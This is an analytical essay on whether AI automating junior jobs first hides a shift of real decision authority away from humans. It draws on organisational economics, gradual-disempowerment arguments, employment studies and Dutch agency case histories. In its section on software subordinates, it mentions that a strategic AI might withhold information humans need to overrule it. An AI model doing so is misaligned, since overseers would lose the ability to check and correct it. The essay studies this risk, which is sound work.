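# Does automating jobs from the bottom up hide a loss of human control?

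## The claim, and what it means to control a decision

Many people expect organisations to automate jobs with AI from the bottom up. Frontline roles, which handle individual cases, customers or pieces of work, would go first, followed by middle managers and then executives, if they are replaced at all. For much of this process, the upper half of the organisation chart would look unchanged, with the same people holding the titles and signing the decisions. The worry is that these people may no longer be making the decisions they sign. Judging whether that has happened requires a fairly exact idea of what it means to control a decision, which economists developed in the 1990s without AI in mind.

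Suppose the head of small-business lending at a mid-sized bank approves four hundred renewals of credit lines every Friday. Some years ago, a dozen analysts read the borrowers' accounts, called the borrowers whose figures looked odd and proposed a new limit for each. Two team leaders argued over the hard cases, and perhaps twenty reached her desk. Now a system reads the accounts, picks the limit, drafts the letter and changes the limit in the bank's ledger as soon as she clicks "approve". Her job description hasn't changed. She can reject any renewal, and the regulator holds her responsible for all of them, but most weeks she rejects none.

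She has formal authority over those loans, which is the recognised right to decide on them, shown by a title, a signature or a legal duty. Real authority is effective control over what the bank decides. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), whose examples all involve people. Shareholders have little control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve without scrutiny whatever the divisions send them.

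A third term is discretion, the room to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. For example, when a bakery has had a bad winter but has a full order book, the bank's rules permit either keeping its old limit or lowering it. An analyst used to make that choice. Delegation requires discretion. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that someone who hands over a task needs an agent whose aims are close enough to her own, and must also leave that agent enough discretion to pursue those aims.

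"Control" is a looser term than any of these. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The head of lending may control the bank's total losses on small loans, because she sets the target and the system hits it, yet have no control over which bakeries get credit. Asking whether "humans have lost control" of a bank is therefore useful only if the question specifies which humans and at what level.

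### How a signature comes apart from a choice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior learns every project's payoff with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the payoffs with probability e. The superior keeps formal authority, so she can always overrule the subordinate.

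If she knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever he thinks. If only he knows them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because it is on average worth something to her, and if she chose blindly she might pick a project that would hurt her badly. If neither of them knows the payoffs, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e.

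Two sets of invented numbers show how far this can move.

| | E = 0.6, e = 0.7 | E = 0.1, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Superior picks her own favourite | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Subordinate's proposal decides | 0.28 | 0.855 |
| Nothing goes ahead | 0.12 | 0.045 |

The superior signs every project that goes ahead in both columns, so an auditor who looked only at signatures would find no difference between them. But the subordinate really chose about 32 per cent of those projects in the left column and about 90 per cent in the right.

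Nobody has to plan the move from left to right. Write B for what the superior gains from her own favourite project, and α for the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence, and in their simplest case it is the chance that both want the same project. The superior keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, the value to her of finding out. With α at 0.9, that value is 0.37B when e is 0.7 and 0.145B when e is 0.95, so she gains less from checking a subordinate who is better informed. She also checks less when she has many subordinates, because she has less attention for each, and when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole show that when the decision is pressing and the subordinate trustworthy enough, the superior does best to approve without looking, as seems to be the case with four hundred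 renewals on a Friday.

Whether she is worse off depends on α. Leaving aside her effort, the superior can expect EB from her own choices and (1 − E)eαB from the subordinate's. At α = 0.9 the total is about 0.85B in the left column and 0.87B in the right, so she does slightly better while choosing a sixth as often, and she avoids most of the work of checking. At α = 0.5 the same move lowers her total from 0.74B to 0.53B. The two columns break even at an α of roughly 0.87. Losing real authority can therefore be sensible, and good results are no evidence that she still has it, since they may only show that the subordinate wants nearly what she wants.

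### Does the model hold when the subordinate is software?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate is a person with his own interests, who benefits privately from some projects through perks, new skills, a chance to show ability or less work. These interests make his favourite project differ from his superior's, and they make him put in less effort when he expects her to overrule him.

The part of the model about effort doesn't apply well to ordinary software. In the original model, a superior has some reason to check less, because doing so encourages subordinates to take initiative. That reason mostly disappears with software, since a credit system analyzes accounts just as thoroughly after a manager overrules it. If anything, this strengthens the case for checking.

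The difference in preferences is harder to dismiss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) concedes that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. It adds that alignment problems, where a system fails to pursue what its users intend, can still produce unwanted behaviour, and that agents may later act for other people whose objectives are unknown. But α can fall below 1 without the machine having any agenda, if somebody trained the system on a target slightly different from the bank's or if its maker built in priorities of its own. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole to commercial AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reaches much the same view about laboratories, where whoever controls which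 hypotheses and alternatives are shown can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

If a future system had aims of its own, the model implies that it might not share what it knows. A subordinate may know things that would make his superior's checking easier. Suppose that he gets a fraction β of his private benefit when she picks her own favourite. He gains from helping her only if β is larger than e. A subordinate who knows the files very well, with e at 0.95, would gain from candour only if his interests matched hers almost perfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the connection to AI, where a strongly strategic system might have reason to withhold the information a human needs to overrule it. The argument is about strongly strategic systems, and the lending software in the example need not be one.

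Motives aside, the subordinate in the model also differs from an automated system because he admits it when he knows nothing. A system set up to return a limit for every borrower returns one whether or not the accounts support it. In the right-hand column, its proposals would then settle 90 per cent of cases instead of 85.5, and the extra cases would be settled by guesses. The superior could no longer justify rubber-stamping every proposal on the grounds that it comes from someone who knows.

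So the part of the model that still holds depends on who has the relevant knowledge and who makes the proposals, and it doesn't assume that machines want power.

### Why people expect the bottom to go first

The best-known account of the order in which AI would take white-collar jobs is "pyramid replacement", a model Luke Drago set out in *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Large firms hire many juniors each year, partly to do simple tasks and partly to have someone to promote. Once an AI agent does the simple tasks for a fraction of a salary, a firm can save money by hiring fewer juniors, without sacking anyone.

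The revised model has six stages. In the first, companies hire fewer entry-level staff. In the second, entry-level hiring stops and junior hiring shrinks quickly. By the third, the entry-level employees have gone and the change begins to reach management. In the fourth, AI performs almost every role. In the fifth, only the C-suite (the chief executive and other top officers) remains, directing a very large number of AI agents. In the sixth, boards at some firms conclude that the AI runs the company better than the officers do, and no human takes part in day-to-day management.

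Drago hedges this more than people who repeat it tend to. The original essay assumes slow to medium AI progress and covers office work in firms with more than about 500 employees, a threshold Drago admits is somewhat arbitrary. Regulation, union pressure, cost and sceptical leaders could all slow the process. Automation could also proceed unevenly within a company, which would then contain several pyramids at different stages. Software engineers might go early at every level of seniority, for example, while some sales staff stay. Industries that depend on prestige or personal relations may resist for longer. Drago calls the last stage the most speculative and expects legal barriers to companies owned by AI agents to hold for a very long time, maybe forever. The revised version allows that long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years. It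 also notes that top executives would naturally decide to keep only themselves, since the decision is theirs.

Pyramid replacement is a theory of jobs, and it explains little about who decides what along the way. The Aghion–Tirole model suggests that the few people left at the top in stage five would have little control, even with obedient machines everywhere below them. They would have an enormous span of control and very well-informed subordinates, and E falls towards zero under these conditions.

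A second argument gives a reason to care about losing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting and striking, and these systems have always needed human labour and thought to run. A government that lives on taxes needs productive citizens. An army needs soldiers, who can refuse an order, and a state needs officials, who use some judgement in applying the law. If machines replace these people, that need disappears, along with the restraint it placed on the systems. The paper cites "rentier states" as a partial precedent, because they live on oil revenue more than on taxes and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

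The argument continues that systems that depend less on people drift from what people want, and that AI follows existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies turn economic power into political influence. In the end, humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Competition is enough to push each organisation along, even if no machine plots anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which politicians ostensibly make the decisions while AI systems advise them on what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. Humans are then "nominally" sovereign, in a position similar to that of the head of lending.

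The same restraint applies, to a degree, within a single organisation. Analysts who read the accounts could object to a policy, apply it leniently, complain to a journalist or leave, and a bank that needed them had to take some notice. But a bank also faces outside restraint from owners, rivals, courts and a regulator, and while humans still run those, losing the internal restraint would not remove all the others. The larger conclusion, that humans would be permanently disempowered, needs further support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegation alone does not establish it, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and incentives, and leave the measurement of lost influence largely to future work. They suggest,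 for instance, counting the major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make.

### Four claims inside one question

The suggestion that bottom-up automation hides a loss of human control combines four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Junior work goes first. Hiring and payroll records by rank can bear this out or refute it. AI might just as well thin out middle management, or change senior tasks as much as junior ones.
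2. The discretion in that work leaves human hands. A job can disappear while its choices pass to a supervisor who still makes them, and some junior jobs never held much discretion to begin with.
3. The humans who remain make the change hard to see. This is a claim about titles, signatures and approval steps, and it fails wherever the reviewers really do stop bad decisions or outsiders can readily tell that they don't.
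4. Another order would hide it less. Here one has to compare bottom-up automation with something else, such as a firm that automated its executives first and kept its clerks.

The first claim does not establish the others, but people who find the overall story convincing have often accepted them because of it. If the first two are true and the third is false, an organisation has given up control visibly, and its directors can decide whether they object. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, the problem is automated decisions that a human merely signs, and the order in which jobs are cut is irrelevant to it.

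### Where discretion can go

The second claim is also ambiguous, because the discretion that frontline workers lose can move to three places, only one of which is a machine.

Automating jobs can increase human control. Suppose that a bank's head of lending chooses the highest risk of default she will tolerate, and the system applies it to every borrower. Twelve analysts used to interpret the bank's policy in twelve ways, and now her interpretation governs all four hundred renewals. She has more control than before, although the analysts have lost their discretion and the borrowers no longer have anyone to plead with.

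Control over a decision can pass to whoever designed and configured the system, inside the organisation or at a vendor. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that the old gap between formal authority and actual control persists with AI agents but moves to the people who design and configure them, where few think to look. Park has some evidence about vendors. Park gave language models twenty business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that favoured profit or speed, then added a line about shareholders, a looming bankruptcy or competitors, and counted how often a model that had preferred caution changed its majority answer. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, switched in 20 of 30 such cases before its maker's final training and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. In a separate task, the models ranked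 the parties to a business decision. Llama's final training cut the share of rankings with shareholders first from 69 per cent to 28 per cent and raised the share with customers first from 8 per cent to 42 per cent.

A company that rents such a model can rewrite its instructions but cannot change that training. Park infers that the choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs the company can still make. The inference is plausible, though the experiment makes it look a little stronger than it is. The models were small and answered short prompts, and the untrained Llama favoured caution so slightly that almost any small influence would reverse its preference. It may also be desirable for a system to halt a contaminated production line even when a sentence in the prompt mentions bankruptcy. The ranking result is more troubling for a board, since few directors could say whose interests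 their software puts first.

Discretion can also go to the machine itself. The lending system might learn from a pattern in old defaults to cut the limits of seasonal businesses, though neither the head of lending nor the vendor intended this, and perhaps nobody could describe the policy. Authority drift happens when real authority moves gradually to the machine while formal authority stays where it was. This is a loss of human control in the strict sense. In the other two cases, some humans have lost control to other humans, which may be just as bad for the bakery but calls for a different remedy.

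One way to tell the three apart is to ask who could have changed the outcome on purpose. If the head of lending can move her number and predict roughly which borrowers will gain, the discretion went to her. If the limits shift after a vendor's update she did not request, and the vendor can explain why, much of the discretion went to the vendor. If the bakery's limit falls and neither of them can say what would have kept it up, the discretion went to the machine, regardless of whose name is on the letter.

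## Finding out which ranks and tasks were automated first

To trace how discretion passed from an organisation's people to its machines, we need to know which tasks the people did and when machines took over each one. Job titles are a poor guide because the tasks within a job can be automated at different times. The bank that lost its twelve credit analysts probably didn't automate all their work at once. Software may have copied figures from borrowers' accounts, which involves no discretion, for years before it set any credit limits.

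Labour economists' task approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which an employer can give to a person or a machine depending on cost and quality. A job disappears only when machines have taken so many of its tasks that the rest don't justify a salary. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, review how this approach developed. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed in 2003 that computers changed the demand for workers according to how routine their tasks were. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later separated two opposing effects. Automation displaces people from existing tasks, but new tasks can also appear that people do better than machines, so nobody can predict what will happen to employment just from what a machine can do.

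Banerjee and colleagues' model suggests one reason why frontline tasks might be automated early. An AI system has a fixed development cost, which its owner can spread over every use. If a lending system costs $200,000 to build and handles 20,000 renewals in a year, that comes to $10 per renewal. A system that cost the same but advised on ten acquisitions would cost $20,000 per acquisition. Frontline work tends to involve many similar cases, which lowers the cost of each one. But the model also includes the cost of errors, and under some conditions middle managers are the most vulnerable group in it, so theory doesn't settle which ranks are automated first.

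### What an exposure score measures

Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or speed up a job's tasks. Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database of some 19,000 tasks and the occupations they belong to. Most of the employment studies use scores from *GPTs Are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average of its tasks' scores.

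Suppose the analyst's job consists of four tasks. Writing letters scores 1, copying figures and proposing limits score 0.5 each, and phoning borrowers scores 0, so the job averages 0.5. The score alone would not distinguish this job from one that also gets 0.5 because AI can do all of its deciding and none of its clerical work.

Exposure scores also ignore rank. O*NET describes occupations, so a trainee programmer and one with twenty years' experience get the same score. The scores estimate what AI could do, which may be very different from what any firm has done with it. Banerjee and colleagues treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, so an auditor with only an exposure score has evidence about only the first. The Eloundou scores are also based on the language models of about 2023, which could not carry out the long pieces of work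 that today's AI agents can.

### What happened to junior jobs at firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked directly for firms that had adopted generative AI. Their study, revised in May 2026, uses LinkedIn résumés and nearly 200 million job postings, and covers about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They searched the postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those in which a firm wanted someone to build generative AI into its own work. They count any firm with at least one of these "GenAI integrator" postings as an adopter. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up under 4 per cent of the firms but 16 per cent of the employment.

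To separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to these firms, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at non-adopters from the change at adopters. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the non-adopters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters for years, and that trend did not change.

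A firm that adopts AI may also be cutting back for other reasons, so they added a third comparison, between juniors and seniors at the same firm in the same quarter. This "triple difference" cancels out anything that affects the whole firm equally, and it again showed a fall in junior employment of about 9 per cent. They also compared occupations with high and low exposure scores. At adopting firms, junior employment in the highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 per cent relative to the others, while senior employment in those occupations kept rising relative to the others.

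The adopters did this mainly by hiring less. Relative to non-adopters, they hired four fewer juniors per quarter, and slightly fewer of their existing juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the four missing hires as an 80 per cent reduction, which probably overstates the change. They divide by an average of 5.06 junior hires per quarter, which appears to cover every firm in the sample, and adopters are about five times as large as the rest. An adopter made around 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer would be closer to a 25 per cent reduction.

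Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested what happened to tasks, which matters more for questions of control. They matched each posting from 1,000 firms to the O*NET tasks it described. After ChatGPT's release, exposed tasks dropped out of junior postings faster at adopters than at other firms, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. They found nothing similar in senior postings. The junior result is only marginally significant by itself, though the contrast between juniors and seniors is a little firmer. They also found no sign that tasks seniors used to do had turned up in junior postings, so the juniors these firms still wanted did not seem to be getting more senior work to replace the tasks they had lost.

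The study classes everyone from associate level upwards as "senior", so it groups newly promoted associates with chief executives. It supports the idea that the most junior jobs are automated first, but it can't show whether middle managers' jobs are automated before executives' jobs.

Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected to automate later. They can't test this directly, but if they are right, people kept doing the work for some time after the headcount started to drop. Anyone using junior employment to date the handover to machines would then put it too early.

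### Evidence from contracts, vacancies and payrolls

The most convincing evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring comes from a November 2026 paper on programmers, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub, which launched an AI coding assistant for businesses, GitHub Copilot, in January 2023. Large firms find it hard to buy software outside their scheduled contract reviews, and GitHub and its customers had set the dates of these reviews before Copilot existed. Some firms therefore had a convenient chance to buy Copilot earlier than others, for reasons that had little to do with their hiring plans.

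A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for a review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower. The review led only a minority of firms to adopt Copilot, so Raymond and Dillon scaled up the effect to estimate it for those firms. Their quarterly technical hiring fell by 29 per cent, from about 55 people to 39, and their hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent. They hired as many experienced engineers as before, but those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold a higher degree. Departures did not rise, and total technical headcount did not change within the year.

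Dillon works for Microsoft, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias the result. A bigger limitation is that the data stop in mid-2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. The size of the effect may be quite different with agents that write whole programs.

Job advertisements show a similar shift. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, compared US software vacancies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Vacancies asking for three years' experience or less fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to those asking for four or more. This relative fall was smaller in other computing jobs and absent in mechanical engineering. But employers also started asking for more experience under the same job titles, so some of the missing junior vacancies may be the same jobs, now counted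 as senior because they require at least four years' experience.

More recent job advertisements show a similar pattern. According to figures from the jobs site Indeed, cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), US entry-level postings fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7 per cent. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Payroll records count people in jobs, so shifting job requirements don't distort them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than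 if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other occupations. The shortfall had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used employers' monthly tax declarations, which cover the entire workforce, to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, while workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. Swedish employers usually have to dismiss their newest staff first, which protects established workers, but the pattern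 is much the same in the United States, which has no such rule.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and the studies that find nothing

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, just after technology firms had hired heavily. Either could have reduced junior hiring even without AI. Lodefalk and colleagues show that this objection holds for the overall number of vacancies in Sweden. They found that job postings started falling as soon as the central bank began raising rates in April 2022, with no clear further drop after ChatGPT's release seven months later. Raymond and Dillon likewise attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to the general contraction.

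The gap between juniors and seniors is harder to explain this way. Lodefalk and colleagues measured their 5.5 per cent fall within individual employers, so the effect of a company-wide hiring freeze would cancel out. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at their adopting firms had been no more sensitive to surprise interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021 than at other firms. Raymond and Dillon found that contract reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and that reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff.

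The payroll evidence is weaker on this point, as its authors acknowledge. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves that gap, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves about 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But controlling for education may hide some of AI's effect, because AI may affect graduates' jobs by doing what people learn at university. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which the same economists wrote earlier that year, reports that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole, so factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

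Some studies find no effect on juniors. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours. An earlier summary, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also holds for early-career jobs. Lodefalk and colleagues note that a closely related study also found no effect in Finland, and that their own result for Sweden barely changed when they gave their sample Finland's mix of industries and occupations. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, mention research on 110 economies in which postings for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

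The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The hiring cuts that Raymond and Dillon measured came to under 0.2 per cent of a firm's workforce per quarter. A year of such cuts would total under 0.8 per cent, well within the Danish margin of 2 per cent. The null result for early-career jobs is harder to reconcile, though national differences in training, employment law and the use of AI may explain part of the discrepancy.

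Differences in method can also easily make studies disagree, as Raymond and Dillon showed by running two standard comparisons on their own data. Firms that eventually bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021, so comparing their later hiring with that boom suggests that AI cut hiring by 10 per cent. But most of the people they hired during the boom stayed, so comparing headcount at the same firms suggests that AI raised technical employment by 7 per cent.

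There is good evidence that AI has reduced the hiring of junior programmers at large firms. For other exposed occupations, the evidence is suggestive and varies between countries. The claim that junior work is automated first therefore has reasonable support in part of the economy, but an auditor can't assume it holds in a hospital or a tax office.

### Why headcount doesn't show who decides

Even perfect employment data would not show whether people had kept control. A bank can hand its decisions to an AI system without dismissing anyone, if its analysts keep their jobs but forward whatever limit the system proposes. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish employers had reorganised work considerably, adding tasks such as overseeing AI, while hours and earnings did not change. Such a reorganisation could shift a great deal of real authority to AI or none, and the employment statistics would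 be the same either way.

Research has paid little attention to this. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work with AI and other new technology. Only 14 dealt with who holds the authority to decide, while 87 dealt with workers' wellbeing and related outcomes.

Frontline work may disappear first because it involves so little discretion, in which case people lose little control when it is automated. Rost and Stephany have some evidence for this. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for entry-level work, and randomly varied the kind of work. When the tasks required judgement and knowledge of the context, managers were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring someone. They also considered it slightly more important to have a person check the output, although they rated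 this as important for both kinds of work.

The managers were answering a hypothetical question, and they may be poor judges of where discretion lies. The survey's examples of standardised work included "handling recurring customer enquiries", but a clerk who answers the same question about late fees forty times a day may waive the fee for a customer who has just been in hospital. That discretion is easy to miss unless somebody asks the clerk.

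Besides listing tasks, O*NET includes survey data on workers' autonomy, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Workers rate their freedom to make decisions without supervision on a five-step scale from none to a lot, and they also report how far they can set their own tasks, priorities and goals. These answers describe whole occupations and average over ranks, so they can show which jobs to examine further, but an auditor still has to mark each task inside the organisation.

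The economist David Deming's work on decision-making in jobs helps identify which tasks involve decisions. He models a decision as a choice between actions whose results are uncertain and depend on the circumstances, and people get better at predicting those results with experience. Proposing a bakery's credit limit is a decision in this sense, but copying the bakery's turnover into a form is not.

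### Making an inventory

An inventory of tasks by rank can be fairly short. For a department like small-business lending, one person might finish it in a couple of weeks.

1. List what people did before automation. Procedure manuals and training notes are a start, and O*NET's task list is useful as a check. Former staff are the best source, because manuals leave out much of what people did by habit.
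2. Write down the rank that did each task, from the pay grade at the time. The studies above use age, years of experience or an algorithm's reading of a résumé, but an organisation has its own records and doesn't need these substitutes.
3. Date the handover from system logs. The date that matters is when most cases first went through without a person doing the task. The purchase of the software and the start of a hiring freeze may both be a year or more too early.
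4. Measure the discretion. Give twenty old files to two people who know the work, and count the files on which they choose differently although the rules allow both answers. If one of them has simply broken a rule, that is an error and doesn't count.
5. Record the hours each task used to take, and sort the list by date.

If nobody who knows the work is left, an auditor can search old files for pairs of similar cases with different outcomes. This is less reliable, because the analyst may have learned something on the phone and not recorded it.

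For the bank, with invented figures, the result might look like this.

| Task | Rank | Hours a week | Files out of 20 with different answers | Machine took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy figures from the accounts | Junior analyst | 200 | 0 | May 2022 |
| Write to the borrower | Junior analyst | 80 | 1 | October 2023 |
| Decide which figures look odd | Analyst | 20 | 8 | February 2024 |
| Phone the borrower and judge the explanation | Analyst | 70 | 9 | Never; calls stopped in February 2024 |
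| Propose the new limit | Analyst | 50 | 7 | February 2024 |
| Settle the hard cases | Team leader | 40 | 10 | Not automated |
| Approve the renewals | Head of lending | 5 | 6 | Not automated |

By the end of 2023, machines had taken over 280 of the analysts' 420 weekly hours, but the analysts kept almost all of their discretion. The changes of February 2024 removed the remaining 140 hours, which included nearly every choice the analysts had made. If the bank cut staff in proportion to hours, its payroll would fall more in the first period, when the analysts lost very little control.

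The phone calls would be easy to overlook because no machine makes them, so they wouldn't appear on a list of automated tasks, even though the judgement that went into them has gone. Deciding which figures look odd determined which borrowers got a chance to explain themselves, but it is also easy to miss because it took only 20 hours a week and probably wasn't in anyone's job description.

This bank automated from the bottom up, whether one counts hours or discretion. Another bank might keep all its counter staff but install a system that sets interest rates for every branch, which a committee of senior managers used to do. Its payroll would hardly change, so the automation would not show up in the junior employment studies. But the first task with much discretion that it automated would have belonged to a senior rank, so the bottom-up account would be wrong for that bank.

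## Tracing where frontline discretion went

An inventory like the bank's shows which choices frontline staff used to make, and an investigator must then find out who or what makes them now. Researchers asked this about welfare offices and police forces long before AI. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carrying it out. They never have enough time, and the rules never fit every situation, so they develop habits about whom to check, whom to believe and when to let something go, and those habits become the policy that the public experiences. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of police officers who don't ticket drivers for going slightly over the speed limit, which in effect raises it.

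If Lipsky was right, an organisation that replaces its frontline staff also changes who makes its policy, even if its written rules stay the same.

### How two Dutch agencies lost their caseworkers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines. For much of the twentieth century, officials at the education ministry treated a grant more as a favour than a right, and had wide discretion over who got one and how much. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student did not need a grant.

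The ministry brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print the officers' decisions. At the bank, automating the clerical work took almost no discretion from the analysts, but at the ministry it created pressure to standardise the earlier steps. Standard letters required a fixed list of possible decisions. That list let officers assess more and more cases by a standard method, and because the method determined exactly what information they needed, the ministry could standardise the forms as well. Rising numbers of applicants added to the pressure. By the early 1980s, an officer could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. Officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, much like the head of lending with her four hundred renewals.

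A new Student Finance Act made the change official in 1986. Staff now typed in the students' forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person assessed the case only if the student objected. From about 1996, the typing jobs began to disappear too, as students and other agencies supplied the data electronically.

Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let her off with a warning. If she got a ticket and didn't pay, a prosecutor looked at the circumstances and could lower the fine or drop the case, and after that a judge might hear it. In 1990, the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central system to process them. Cameras came to record most speeding, police staff entered the data, and a new collection agency's computers sent out the fines. Nobody with any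 power to judge the case looked at it unless the driver appealed, which few did. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the new law didn't allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis describe three stages of this process.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
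| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Central figures | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the rules | Ample | Little | None |

They conclude that discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who have to turn a law into definitions and decision trees and make choices wherever the law is vague. For example, the designers of the student grants system chose one reading of the travel expense rules, which an administrative court later rejected. Their reading applied to every applicant, whereas an officer who misread the rules would have affected only the applicants she handled.

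*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) likewise finds that discretion tends to move from many frontline officials to a few designers and data analysts. Leniency also becomes harder. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that an official could soften a rule for one person, but once the rule is in the software, somebody has to redesign the system to soften it.

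Some of the officials' discretion went to Parliament rather than to the designers. The 1986 Act spelled out the assessment in great detail, and the 1990 reform set fixed fines. That is arguably a gain in democratic control, and few people would want decisions to depend on an official's views on sewing again. Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge these benefits, but they are troubled that politicians approved the new regulations and the spending on computers without ever explicitly debating whether they wanted the overall change. They also limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed laws, and leave open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing.

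### Does discretion survive on the front line?

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Buffat (2015) contrasts the "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion, with the "enablement thesis", that technology also gives frontline workers new resources. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found some evidence that discretion survives. Frontline workers in their study made only partial use of a new digital tool and still preferred to deal with clients in the traditional way.

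The curtailment thesis has had few quantitative tests. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors, 82 of whom used a system that turned their observations into a verdict they could not depart from without a supervisor's permission. These 82 reported slightly less discretion than their colleagues, though the difference wasn't significant at the 5 per cent level, and a slightly stricter style of enforcement. The difference in discretion did not explain the strictness. The survey is weak evidence for either side because it measured discretion with a single question, which was about the agency's enforcement policy and not its software.

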